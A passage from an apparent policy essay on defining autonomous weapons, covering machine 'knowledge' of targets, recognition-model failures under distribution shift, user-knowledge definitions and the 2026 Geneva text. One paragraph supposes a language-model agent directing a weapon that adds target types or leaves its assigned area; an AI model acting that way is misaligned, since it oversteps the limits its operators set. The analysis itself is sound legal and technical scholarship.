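Nozick's two conditions correspond roughly to the 2 per cent and 95 per cent rates, which are the same in both places. Many philosophers now prefer a condition called safety, which requires a belief to be true in all the nearby situations in which the person holds it. Safety is closer to the share of alarms that are right, so whether the model meets it depends on the traffic. Two philosophers could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the model knows anything on the road.

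The 2 per cent would not stay fixed in practice either, because it is an average over the vehicles the testers used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* recounts an example that Goldman discussed in 1976. Henry drives through a district full of barn façades and happens to point at the only real barn. His eyesight is good, and his belief that it is a barn is true. He would know it was a barn in a district without façades, but here he doesn't, because he would have said the same of any façade.

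Armies deliberately use dummy tanks as façades. A drone that dives on the one real tank among the dummies is in much the same position as Henry. Goldman once suggested, in reply to a different puzzle, that reliability might count only in environments that nobody has arranged to make the believer right or wrong. That would exclude many of the environments a drone is likely to meet in war.

Whether a pressure mine knows what it attacks depends on which proposition it is supposed to know. If the proposition is "at least 150 kilograms is pressing on the plate", a working TM-62M is almost never wrong when it fires, wherever it lies. If the proposition is "a tank is on the plate", its reliability depends on what uses the road. On the fenced track that only enemy tanks use, every detonation is correct. The mine also meets Nozick's first condition there, because if no tank were on the plate, nothing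 would be. Judged by reliability alone, that mine knows its target better than the drone over the main road does. Anyone who denies that the mine knows anything has to rely on the condition that knowledge requires belief.

Neither weapon has an output for whether the object is a military objective, which is a separate question and the one that matters in IHL. Tanks are military objectives by nature, so a good tank detector comes close to detecting military objectives, but a detector of lorries or buses would not.

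### Recognising a vehicle from the ground around it

Researchers in military target recognition have worried for two decades that their models give right answers for the wrong reasons. Their main benchmark is MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar images of ten vehicles. This kind of radar forms a picture from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several methods scored high on MSTAR by exploiting the ground, which looked the same in the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) later measured how much the background contributes to a network's answers and proposed using that figure to measure how much the network relies on something other than the target.

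*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated such tests with a modern network. Networks given the whole MSTAR image now score about 99 per cent. Shaya blanked out the vehicle and most of the picture, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. It still identified 73.3 per cent of the missing vehicles, where guessing would get 10 per cent. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection covering 40 models of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, the network scored 63.3 per cent with the vehicles removed, against 2.5 per cent for guessing.

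These figures show that a network can identify the vehicles from the ground around them. Because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, the figures do not establish whether a network shown the whole image uses the ground. A network that saw little except the vehicle also did well, scoring 98.5 per cent on MSTAR and 87.3 per cent on the newer set, so the vehicles also carry enough information to identify them.

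Tests in new scenes provide better evidence. Shaya trained networks on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent in the familiar scenes to 22.8 per cent in the new ones. When most of the background was removed in both training and testing, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore lowered accuracy in the new scenes, but most of the loss remained without it, so what the network had learned about the vehicles themselves also transferred poorly.

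Pretraining on a large stock of radar images has not clearly helped, though researchers had hoped it would. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 such images, and found it better than the ordinary network at naming vehicles from the background alone. In the new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent, below the ordinary network. The official benchmark results put it slightly ahead, so the ranking is uncertain, but both networks do badly.

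Another of Shaya's experiments is closer to the case that would worry a lawyer, in which an army's reference library holds images of most vehicles from most angles, but with some gaps. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle models seen from two heights and ten seen from only one, then tested it at the height where the ten were missing. With the largest gap between the two heights, the network correctly identified only 9 per cent of the images of those ten models, compared with 22.4 per cent when no model had training images at the test height. It labelled 89.5 per cent of them as one of the other 30 models. It identified 68.6 per cent of the images of those 30 correctly, so a user who tested it only on them would have thought it fairly competent.

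Shaya calls these mistakes confident identifications, which goes a little beyond the experiment. The experiment recorded the label the network chose but not the label's score, and the network could not answer "unknown". Still, a drone with a similar gap could label a civilian vehicle as a military one, and the label would not reveal the gap.

### Cameras in unfamiliar places

The drone uses a camera, and camera-based detectors are trained on more data than radar networks. They also lose accuracy under distribution shift, though less than radar networks do in most tests. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut everyday objects out of photographs and placed them, unchanged, on other natural backgrounds. Five current detectors missed between 90 and 227 per cent more objects than they had in the original photographs. At those rates, a detector that had missed ten objects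 in a hundred would miss between 19 and 33. In Nozick's terms, the detectors failed the condition that they would flag the object if it were there.

False alarms fell by between 33 and 61 per cent in the same experiment, but Zlotnikov and colleagues had deliberately chosen backgrounds that contained no detectable objects, so the detectors had little to mistake for a target. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how often they would raise false alarms on a road full of lorries. Such errors are more serious than missed tanks, which waste money, because a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank can kill the farmer.

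Image-based landmine detectors have the same difficulty. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) compared 35 versions of nine kinds of detector, trained on images of surface mines in Italy and tested both there and in the United States. The best score in Italy was 0.908, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed mines and false alarms. The best score in the United States was 0.799, from a different detector, which found 67.5 per cent of the mines. They also describe an earlier drone study in which accuracy fell from 99.3 to 71.5 per cent when the test images came from a wholly separate set.

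They also found that labeling errors caused some of the apparent loss in the original data. Someone had swapped the labels of the two mine types in the American images, and correcting this raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 points. Published losses under distribution shift can therefore be too large as well as too small, and an inspector who relied on mislabeled images would misjudge a good weapon.

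Developers can recover some of the accuracy a model loses in unfamiliar conditions. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues, whose project included the US Army Research Laboratory, used generated images to adapt vehicle detectors to new regions. Scores improved by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original region. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that training on images with altered backgrounds improved results on ordinary photographs as well as on altered ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under gradually worsening conditions and found that larger networks held up better than smaller ones of the same family, but the ranking of different models changed with the kind of disturbance.

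The radar networks classified nine times as many vehicles correctly in the new scenes as guessing would have. Learned models therefore have a real ability to recognise objects, but its limits are hard to see within the conditions in which people trained and tested them.

### Whether the score reveals the limits

A detector that signalled its uncertainty would ease much of this problem. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, calls a detector calibrated when its scores match the chance that it is right, so that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. A drone that attacked only when a calibrated detector gave a score of at least 0.95 might seem to know its target in any reasonable sense.

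But the two-place example undermines this even if the weather and scenery stay the same. The score depends only on the image, and the same image can come from the assembly area or the main road. A score that is right nine times in ten where tanks are common will be right much less often where they are rare, unless somebody adjusts it for how common tanks are in each place.

The survey reports that detectors can become overconfident or underconfident in a new setting, and that the error can differ between classes of object. Well-calibrated confidence scores also do not guarantee accurate detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of foggy street scenes in which researchers improved the calibration of the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

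The older finding that neural networks are overconfident is still often repeated as a general truth, but it has become less accurate. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on data like their training data and better calibrated when the data shift away from it. Standard corrections improved calibration on familiar data, but they stopped helping as the data shifted and made calibration worse in extreme cases. But *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that combine vision and language, warns of high-confidence false predictions on unfamiliar images. A drone's users could not tell from these studies whether their own model would be overconfident or underconfident, so they would have to measure it.

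### Looking inside the network

An inspector who could find a concept of "tank" inside the network would have less need to argue from error rates. Researchers have found units in vision networks that respond mainly to one kind of object or part, such as dogs or wheels, so the numbers inside these networks are not all meaningless. But a unit that responds to tanks in the test images might be responding to something else that appears with them.

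Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Heiligers and Huizing examined a radar network in 2018 and concluded that it relied on the ground for six of the ten MSTAR vehicles, even though it was 97.6 per cent accurate. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) cautions that an image with a piece missing is unlike the training data, and that earlier research had not examined whether explanations of a detector's output remain faithful when the detector is used in another place. A heat map centred on a turret in one country would be some evidence that the detector has a concept of a tank there, and weaker evidence that it has one elsewhere.

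### Would the same reasoning credit a mine?

The argument so far has assumed that a high score can count as a belief. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) offers a way to decide whether it can. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. They can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He holds that if people can predict a thing's behaviour reliably and extensively this way, it really is a believer, whatever it is made of.

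Saying that a mine believes a tank is on top of it and wants to destroy the tank correctly predicts the explosion, but so does knowing the fuze's firing load. Dennett dismisses a similar story about a lectern that wants to stay where it is, because the story adds no power to predict. Unlike the lectern, the mine responds to something, which makes it more like Dennett's thermostat, to which he grants a handful of beliefs, half in jest. He points out that the same device could control a water level or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is about heat. A mine's pressure switch could likewise ring a doorbell, so on this view the mine has only a minimal belief, which is not about tanks.

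According to Dennett, a device's states acquire more definite content as it gains more ways of learning about the world and acting on it. By this standard, the drone's states have more definite content than the mine's. Its trained model works only on images of roughly the right kind, so it couldn't be reused in an unrelated device such as a doorbell. A person who watched the drone pass over two lorries and turn towards a half-hidden tank would predict its next move more easily by supposing that it was looking for tanks than by calculating with 1.2 million pixel values. But the drone has only one source of information and one way to act on it, and it can't, for example, wait to see who climbs out of the vehicle.

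The experiments also show where this way of predicting fails. The radar network mostly stops recognising vehicles when they move from bare soil to a factory yard, but an observer who credits it with beliefs about vehicles would expect it to keep recognising them. To predict the failure, the observer has to go back to the design and check what was in the training images.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would set a stricter standard, under which we can speak of an animal's wants when it seeks food in many different ways and no single mechanism explains just those cases. A mine does not meet this standard, because a single switch explains everything it does. The drone is a harder case. The images that make it dive have no simple physical property in common, which counts in its favour, but one fixed calculation produces every attack.

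Dennett thinks that separating real believers from things people merely find it useful to treat as believers would be an endless task unless somebody ended it "by fiat". A treaty could draw that line by fiat, but its drafters would still have to choose something to measure, as they would for selection.

### The machine's aims

Intent can be handled in the same way. Suppose the drone dives on a combine harvester. One observer says that it wanted to destroy a tank and mistook the harvester for one. Another says that it wanted to hit whatever gave a high score, and succeeded. Both descriptions predict every attack the drone will make. Dennett accepts that when two interpretations fit equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right. A rule against weapons that intend to attack civilian objects would therefore cover the drone on one description but not the other, and no test could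 decide between them. The criminal intent of whoever launched the drone is a separate matter.

Software agents built on language models have a better claim to aims of their own, because they can pursue an instruction by many routes and revise their plans. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the main theories of belief and desire suggest such agents can have both. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing a system as an agent is useful, or even indispensable, for explaining it, that is at least good evidence that it is one. It also reports the objection that a system's outputs may not reflect stable internal states. If such an agent directed a weapon, a criterion based on intent would no longer exclude every weapon. But a drafter worried about such a weapon could prohibit specific actions, such as adding new types of target or leaving its assigned area, without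 having to settle whether the weapon intended them.

### What would go wrong in a treaty

Suppose a treaty covered only weapons that know their targets, and that a weapon counted as knowing if at least 90 per cent of its alarms were right. The treaty would cover the drone in the assembly area, where it is mostly accurate, but not over the main road, where most of its victims would be civilians. A unit could therefore change whether the treaty applied to the drone by flying it the fifty kilometres between them.

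The treaty would also favour crude weapons. A manufacturer could avoid it by training the model on fewer images, and it probably wouldn't cover the mine anywhere, since few governments would agree that a mine believes anything. If they did agree, the treaty would cover the mine on the fenced track but not an identical mine on a public road.

Inspectors would find such a test very hard to apply. For 90 per cent of the alarms on the main road to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless vehicle in 1,900, instead of one in 50. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to show it about 5,700 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. That number is enough only if the test vehicles resemble those on the road and the errors are independent. The testers would also have to start again after every software update. And they would need to know how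 many tanks were on the road, which the army using the drone may not know and its enemy will not disclose.

Supporters of a knowledge test can fairly reply that recognition matters even if "knowledge" is the wrong word for it. A drone can spare a tractor that a mine would destroy, and better training can make it do so more often. The mine's mistakes are also much easier to foresee than the drone's. A legal instrument that ignored these differences would treat a carefully tested model the same as a poorly tested one.

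This reply is a better argument for rules on using such weapons than for a definition of them. A treaty could require developers to test a model on the terrain and traffic where an army means to use it, and to test it again after retraining. Shaya proposes a similar safeguard for radar. Since users always know the angle of an image, the system can refer the image to an analyst whenever the library holds no image of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle. Rules like these can specify the error rate, the place and the kind of object, which the word "knows" leaves open. A limit on the share of attacks that may hit the wrong kind of object would rule out both the drone and the mine on the main road.

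## Definitions that turn on what the human user knows

Under the user-knowledge test, a drone's autonomy depends on how much the people who launch it have settled beforehand, so a lawyer need not decide whether the drone can know what a tank is. If an operator marks one tank on a screen and sends a drone to attack it, the drone is not autonomous, because the operator has determined the target. The same drone counts as autonomous when the operator sends it to find any tank within ten square kilometres.

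According to Taddeo and Blanchard, the GGE noted in 2018 that technical criteria alone would make a poor threshold, because autonomy is a spectrum and people's understanding of it shifts as technology advances. The group thought that dealing with responsibility required focusing on the human element in the use of force.

### Three official versions

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by what they do and treats the user's ignorance as a consequence. Because sensor readings and a target profile trigger the strike, the ICRC explains, the user does not "choose, or even know" which target the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where it will strike. A drafter could make that ignorance the test, since many of the ICRC's legal concerns follow from it. The ignorance comes in degrees, and the ICRC (2019) wrote in a paper for the GGE that the problems it causes grow as the environment or the task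 becomes more complex, or as the weapon gains freedom of action in time and space.

Choosing a target is different from knowing what it is. Scharre and Horowitz write that the people supervising automatic defences such as ship guns are aware of the specific targets but do not decide on each attack. Conversely, an operator who marks a dummy tank, believing it to be real, has chosen the target without knowing what it is. The ICRC also uses a third verb in its 2026 position paper, which describes a user who cannot "determine in advance" who or what the weapon will strike. "Determine" is probably the best of the three verbs for a legal text. On a strict reading, users determine the target if their own decisions about the weapon, the area and the time leave only one possible object, and they know which one it is.

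The Dutch definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by two bodies that advise the government on international affairs and international law. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after humans decide to deploy it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped" by human intervention. Operators of the Harpy, the report's main example, know what type of target it will look for, in which area and for how long, but not which radar it will hit. The report concludes that the definitive decision to use force moves to when someone deploys and activates the weapon.

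The condition about stopping the attack makes the Dutch definition narrower than the ICRC's. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch ship-defence gun similar to the Phalanx, can pick its own targets, but the definition excludes it because the crew can intervene. The words "on the understanding" also refer to what the user believes at launch, which may be wrong. Suppose a unit launches a drone expecting to be able to recall it by radio, but the enemy then jams the link. Read literally, the definition does not cover the drone, even though nobody can stop it.

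The American directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than fully autonomous, if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of such a group, but says that a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not qualify. Software may find potential targets, point them out, rank the selected ones and steer the missile, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack.

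The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that lock on after launch. Such a missile flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever fits its parameters. The pilot has to time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker switches on. The directive requires tactics that "maximize the probability" of this, but sets no minimum. If the target has had time to move, the probability may be low even with the best tactics.

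This wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would mitigate them if the revision reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement.

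### What there is to know

A user may know which individual object the weapon will hit, what class of object it is, where and when the strike will happen, and how the weapon behaves. For example, an operator may lock one missile on to a particular tank 30 seconds' flight away, while another missile can spend two hours searching ten square kilometres for any tank of the same model.

| What the user may know | Missile locked on one tank | Missile sent to find any tank of that model |
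|---|---|---|
| Individual object | The tank the operator marked | Unknown |
| Class | A tank, if the operator identified it correctly | A tank, if the seeker identifies it correctly |
| Place | Within about 330 metres of where it is now, if it drives at 40 km/h | Anywhere in the ten square kilometres |
| Time | In about 30 seconds | At any point in two hours, or never |
| Behaviour of the weapon | How easily it loses its lock | Which other vehicles it takes for that model |

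If the legal test were whether the user had specified a class of target, neither missile would be autonomous, because both users specified a model of tank. Only the second missile would be autonomous if the test were whether the user had specified the individual object. The American directive requires an individual object or a particular group, so it explicitly states that a model of tank is too general.

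A user can also know which object a weapon will attack without knowing when or where. Scharre and Horowitz think weapons may become able to recognise one specific ship or tank by its unique signature. A navy could then send out a weapon to hunt a single named warship for a month, and the warship might be next to a ferry when the weapon found it. Under the American directive, this weapon would be semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. Its status under the ICRC's wording is uncertain. The user has not determined when or where the strike will happen, but the ICRC also says that locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

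A soldier who buries a mine, by contrast, knows the place to within a metre but not the victim or the time. The ICRC's definition includes mines, so it cannot require the user to be ignorant of all three of object, time and place. On the ICRC's view, it must be enough for the user not to know the object and at least one of the other two.

Satellite-guided bombs and cruise missiles fly to a location that someone has chosen. A cruise missile may take several hours to arrive, and Scharre and Horowitz explain that whoever launches it relies on the nature of the target and a general idea of who is likely to be nearby. If the target is a bridge, the delay hardly weakens the claim that the user has determined the target. If the target is a parked lorry, the user still knows the place and roughly the time of the strike, but may no longer know whether the lorry is there.

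The Dutch report holds that a commander must know how likely the system is to misread its sensors, and whether its settings leave room for attacks on false targets. Requiring this knowledge of how the weapon behaves is a sensible condition for using it, but would work badly as part of a definition. If a well-trained officer and a poorly trained one launched identical drones at the same area, only the poorly trained officer's drone might count as autonomous. An army could then take its drones out of a treaty by training its officers.

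### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

Even an operator who has seen the target knows only where it was when they last saw it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how quickly that knowledge can become outdated.

Suppose a scout sees a tank in a certain area, where tanks stay for 60 minutes on average. Suppose also that departures are random, so that the tank is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already been there, and that it doesn't come back. The chance that it stays through the first minute is roughly 59/60, through the first two minutes (59/60)², and so on. With shorter and shorter steps, the chance that it is still there after t minutes becomes

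e^(−t/60)

The tank's departure is only half of the problem, because other vehicles may arrive. If vehicles that the weapon's seeker would accept, tanks or not, drive into the area at random once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one has come after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/120)

| Time since the scout saw the tank | Chance that it is still there | Chance that another acceptable vehicle has come |
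|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 4% |
| 20 minutes | 72% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 39% |
| 6 hours | 0.2% | 95% |

A weapon that arrives after five minutes will very probably find the tank the scout saw and little else. After six hours the tank has almost certainly gone, and a weapon that accepts similar vehicles as targets will hit one that arrived later, if it hits anything. The person who launched the weapon may have had the same tank in mind in both cases.

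The same arithmetic helps explain why Scharre and Horowitz put the HARM missile and the Harpy in different classes, although both attack radars. If a mobile radar also stays in place for an hour on average, it has a 93 per cent chance of still being there after four and a half minutes, which is as long as a HARM can fly. The Harpy can fly for 2.7 hours, after which the chance is about 7 per cent. A user who wanted to be 95 per cent sure that the radar was still there would have to strike within about three minutes of the last sighting.

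Real vehicles are less random than this. If every tank stayed for exactly an hour and the scout saw this one arrive, the scout would know where it was for that hour and know afterward that it had left. A tank with a broken engine may stay for a week, while a crew that hears a drone overhead will probably leave early. So the percentages would be little help to a drafter, and a single limit on the age of a sighting would be too strict for bridges and too loose for mobile rocket launchers.

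Groups of vehicles add a complication. Tan gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it unclear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks, and suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement. In the model above, if there were ten tanks and each left independently, about seven would still be in the area after 20 minutes, but the chance that all ten were there would be under 4 per cent. In practice, tanks scatter together and for the same reason, so their departures are not independent. Either way, the operator may still be right about most of the tanks but wrong about the formation, and the directive's category depends on whether the operator selected the individual tanks or the formation.

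A new look at the target after launch updates what the user knows. Operators of the latest Tomahawk cruise missile can give it a new target in flight through a communications link, as Scharre and Horowitz note. Locking the seeker onto a vehicle also helps, because the seeker follows the vehicle and the user no longer needs to know its position. But the user cannot learn from a lock that a crew has surrendered, or that a bus now carries civilians. The ICRC therefore wants users to account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike, which is easier for a flight of 30 seconds than for one of three hours.

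### Mines and artillery

This approach is attractive mainly because it needs no theory of machine minds. Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon as one meant to pick and attack targets when no person has decided on those particular targets. They reserve the word "decision" for people to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will, and they suggest "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" as clearer names. An investigator could apply this definition using orders, mission files and the images that operators marked. It would make no difference whether the seeker used a trained network or a hand-written rule.

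But the test brings mines back in, because the soldier who lays a mine does not know who or what will set it off. Scharre and Horowitz accept this but would still keep ordinary mines out of the discussion because they are simple, predictable and stay where somebody put them. These are fair reasons to worry less about what a mine will do next, but none of them appears in the definition, which depends on whether a person decided on the specific target. In a footnote, they add that keeping control of a mine depends on accurate records and on holding the ground around it. An army that retreats may lose both, and its knowledge of where the mines are then fails as the tank sighting did. They treat the encapsulated torpedo mine as a special case, closer to a loitering munition, since its torpedo leaves the place that people chose.

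The ICRC accepts this result, and a drafter who does not can exclude mines by name.

Artillery is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a battery fires 40 shells into a wood where it believes enemy infantry are hiding. In a speech, the ICRC's then president, Maurer, asked how armies would protect civilians if the people using an autonomous weapon did not know exactly what it would destroy, or where and when. The gunners do not know exactly what their shells will destroy either, even if they know the place and time. Scharre and Horowitz point out that people have used weapons without seeing the target area since the invention of the catapult. They object to standards of human control that a campaign group proposed in 2014 because, applied strictly, these would ban whole classes of weapon that date back that far. Governments that own howitzers would reject a definition that made every howitzer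 an autonomous weapon.

One reply is to add the ICRC's condition that sensor readings must trigger the attack. This excludes an ordinary shell, which has no target profile to match. A second reply, which also kept shells out of the trigger test, is that the gunner has already fixed the place and the time. The definition could therefore require that the user not know either the time or the place, in addition to not knowing the target.

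Shells that fail to explode are a problem for the second reply. Suppose one of the 40 lies in the wood until a forester disturbs it two years later. The gunners did not know whom it would hit or when, so under the second reply it has become an autonomous weapon. The American directive explicitly excludes unexploded ordnance. The sensor condition excludes the shell without a special exception, because nobody gave its damaged fuze a target profile.

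So the sensor condition is the better fix, but its drawback is that the sensor, rather than the user's ignorance, now distinguishes the tank-hunting drone from the howitzer. The result is close to the trigger test with an exception for targets that the user has already determined. The GGE's characterization of September 2026 has an exclusion of this kind.

### One weapon in both classes

The exception still changes some results, because it makes a weapon's status depend on how people use it. Gunners can fire the same BONUS shell at a column of tanks that a scout saw a minute ago, or at a valley where there might be tanks. If the test accepts a known group as a determined target, as the American directive does, the shell is autonomous only in the second case. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that one has to examine the doctrine and procedures for using a weapon as well as its technical specifications.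 They are not very worried about this, because short flight times discourage people from firing without a known target. A submarine captain who fired a Wren torpedo into the empty ocean would merely waste it. That argument becomes weaker as drones get cheaper and stay in the air for longer.

Tan gives the current example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve or abort each attack. Users reportedly run the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, although its technology would allow it to be an autonomous one.

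Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon was used autonomously. A 2021 UN report described the use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya without a data link between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous there. STM, the Turkish company that makes it, disputes this and says that a human operator fully controls its precision strikes. Under the user-knowledge test, the missing link does not settle the question. If an operator had marked a particular vehicle before the drone flew out of contact, the target was already determined. An inspector could not learn this from the wreckage alone and would need the operator's records.

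Because the test depends on how a weapon is used, it is also hard to apply to rules on production and stockpiles, since nobody knows how a soldier will fire a missile that is still in storage. The American directive deals with this by looking at modes of operation. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for its approval procedure, and only a weapon with no intended autonomous mode qualifies for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. A treaty could do the same for stockpiles and judge each attack by how the weapon was actually used, but its stockpile rules would then depend on what the makers intended.

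A definition that depends on how a weapon is used is less of a problem for rules about attacks, since most of the law of war regulates what people do with weapons. A commander who wants to stay outside the restrictions can find out what is in the valley before firing, and giving armies a reason to look first is a point in the test's favor.

An operator can select a target while knowing very little about it. Someone who clicks on a box that software has drawn around a vehicle has selected it in the directive's sense, but may know only what the software reported. Something similar is normal in air combat. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range without a picture of it, relying on computer-processed radar data, identification signals and a general understanding of the situation. Few people would call that missile autonomous, but a treaty that required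 users to have independent information about every target would cover it, along with a good part of modern air warfare. If any click counted as a selection, however, an army could keep its weapons outside the treaty by having someone click on each target the software proposed.

Selecting a group raises the same problem on a larger scale. An officer might claim to have selected "the tanks in that valley" without having seen any of them. The directive rules out general classes but, as Tan complains, leaves unclear how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. A drafter could require that someone has observed the group's members recently enough for the type of target.

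### How the test sorts the eight weapons

The table uses the version with the sensor condition and counts a target as determined if the user has located either the individual object or a particular group.

| Weapon | What the user leaves undetermined | Autonomous under the user-knowledge test? | Dutch definition of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Which vehicle, and when | Yes | Arguably, if weight is a criterion for selecting |
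| Influence mine | Which ship, and when | Yes | Arguably, unless its users can switch it off |
| CAPTOR | Which submarine, when, and exactly where | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor-fuzed submunition | Which vehicle in the area below | Only if the crew has not located a particular group | Probably; the report lists it as sharing most of the Harpy's features |
| Harpy | Which radar, when and where | Yes, unless the user has located one radar and no other can be in reach | Yes |
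| Phalanx | Which missile, and when | Yes, in automatic mode | No, because the crew can stop it |
| Drone with a lock | At most, the exact point of impact | No | No |
| Drone with a learned model | Which vehicle, when and where | Yes | Yes, unless its users can stop the attack |

Whether users know exactly what a weapon will strike and when is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Phalanx's crew does not know which missile will come or when, but on the open sea they can be fairly sure that whatever triggers the gun will be flying fast towards the ship. The unit that launches the tank-hunting drone also does not know which target it will strike or when, but may be wrong about much more, including what kind of object it will attack.

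That unit could try to take the drone out of the class by sending it after one tank that a scout has just seen. If the scout saw the tank three minutes ago and it has been driving at 40 kilometres an hour, it may be anywhere within two kilometres of that spot. That circle covers more than twelve square kilometres, which is larger than the drone's original search area, and the unit would have to know that there was no other vehicle there that the model would classify as a tank.

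## The description states agreed in Geneva in September 2026

The GGE combined several of these tests. Paragraph 25 of its final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do, but excludes it if the people behind the attack have determined the target themselves. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the agreement, which is every party to the CCW. The agreement is less firm than that number suggests. In den Bosch, the group's chair, had told delegates he was asking only whether they could live with the text, not whether they agreed with it.

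The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a series of unofficial transcripts of the negotiation, produced by speech-recognition software. The software sometimes transcribes "lethal force" as "little force", so quotations probably contain small errors. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists six drafts and sets of suggestions between December 2025 and 3 September 2026, and the wording was still changing in the last week, so a phrase from one of those drafts may not be in the adopted paragraph. The best guide to the final meaning is a statement that In den Bosch read out on the last day, a few hours before adoption, to record how the group understood the text.

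### The parts of the paragraph

Paragraph 25 has an opening sentence and three sub-paragraphs:

- **Opening sentence.** It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. In the drafts, the system had to do this without intervention by a human being operating it.
- **Sub-paragraph (a).** A weapon stays within the description if people have only set its potential targets or their characteristics beforehand. It falls outside if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.
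- **Sub-paragraph (b).** A weapon does not fall outside merely because a particular use damages objects or injures people without killing anyone.
- **Sub-paragraph (c).** The description does not prejudge future understandings. In the drafts, this explicitly left room to include or exclude particular types of system later.

The delegates spent much of 31 August debating the word "lethal", which is part of the group's mandate. Russia wanted to limit the description to systems "causing death to a person". Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until someone had fired it. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb to an autonomous weapon but survived. In den Bosch proposed adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence, and Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise. In his statement of 4 September, recorded in the United Nations transcript,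 In den Bosch said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, "including the manner of engagement". A Harpy that destroys an unmanned radar would therefore still qualify, because it could have killed people.

Delegations also disagreed over which components belong to the system. Earlier drafts called them "functionally integrated". Russia wanted to be sure that this covered weapons whose sensors, command unit and warhead are in separate places. Israel worried that it would also cover outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. On 31 August In den Bosch changed the wording to components "that operate together", which most delegations found easier to understand. Australia said that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that merely pass information to an autonomous weapon. This is some evidence against the very wide reading that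 Sari thought possible, which would include analytical software. But Australia was speaking only for itself, and software that passes a target's position to a missile can fairly be said to operate together with it.

### Whether "identify" leaves mines out

The list of things the weapon must be able to do has changed since 2024, when the wording was "select and engage". For a time, identifying a target was an alternative to selecting one, as Norway recalled in the United Nations transcript of the morning of 31 August. By December 2025, the rolling text from the GGE on LAWS required a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". If I, S and E stand for the three abilities, the versions run from the widest to the narrowest as follows:

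(I or S) and E

S and E

I and S and E

Norway called the move to the narrowest version a big concession. It could accept the change because sub-paragraph (a) made clear that a weapon still fits the description when an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

Suppose an operator marks five tanks on a screen, and a drone that cannot recognise tanks chooses one of the five and attacks it. The 2024 wording would cover the drone because it selects and engages the target, but the later wording arguably would not, because the operator identified the tanks.

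A pressure mine is a harder case. If identifying a target means registering that something fits a profile, the mine does so crudely, and the ICRC accepts weight as a profile. If it means recognising what kind of thing the object is, the mine does not, because it responds the same way to a loaded lorry and a tank. The second reading is closer to ordinary speech and gives "identify" a meaning that "select" does not already cover. A government that wants to keep its mines out of a future instrument therefore has a better argument than it had in 2024, though the argument doesn't help much with CAPTOR or the Quickstrike mines, which classify what they detect.

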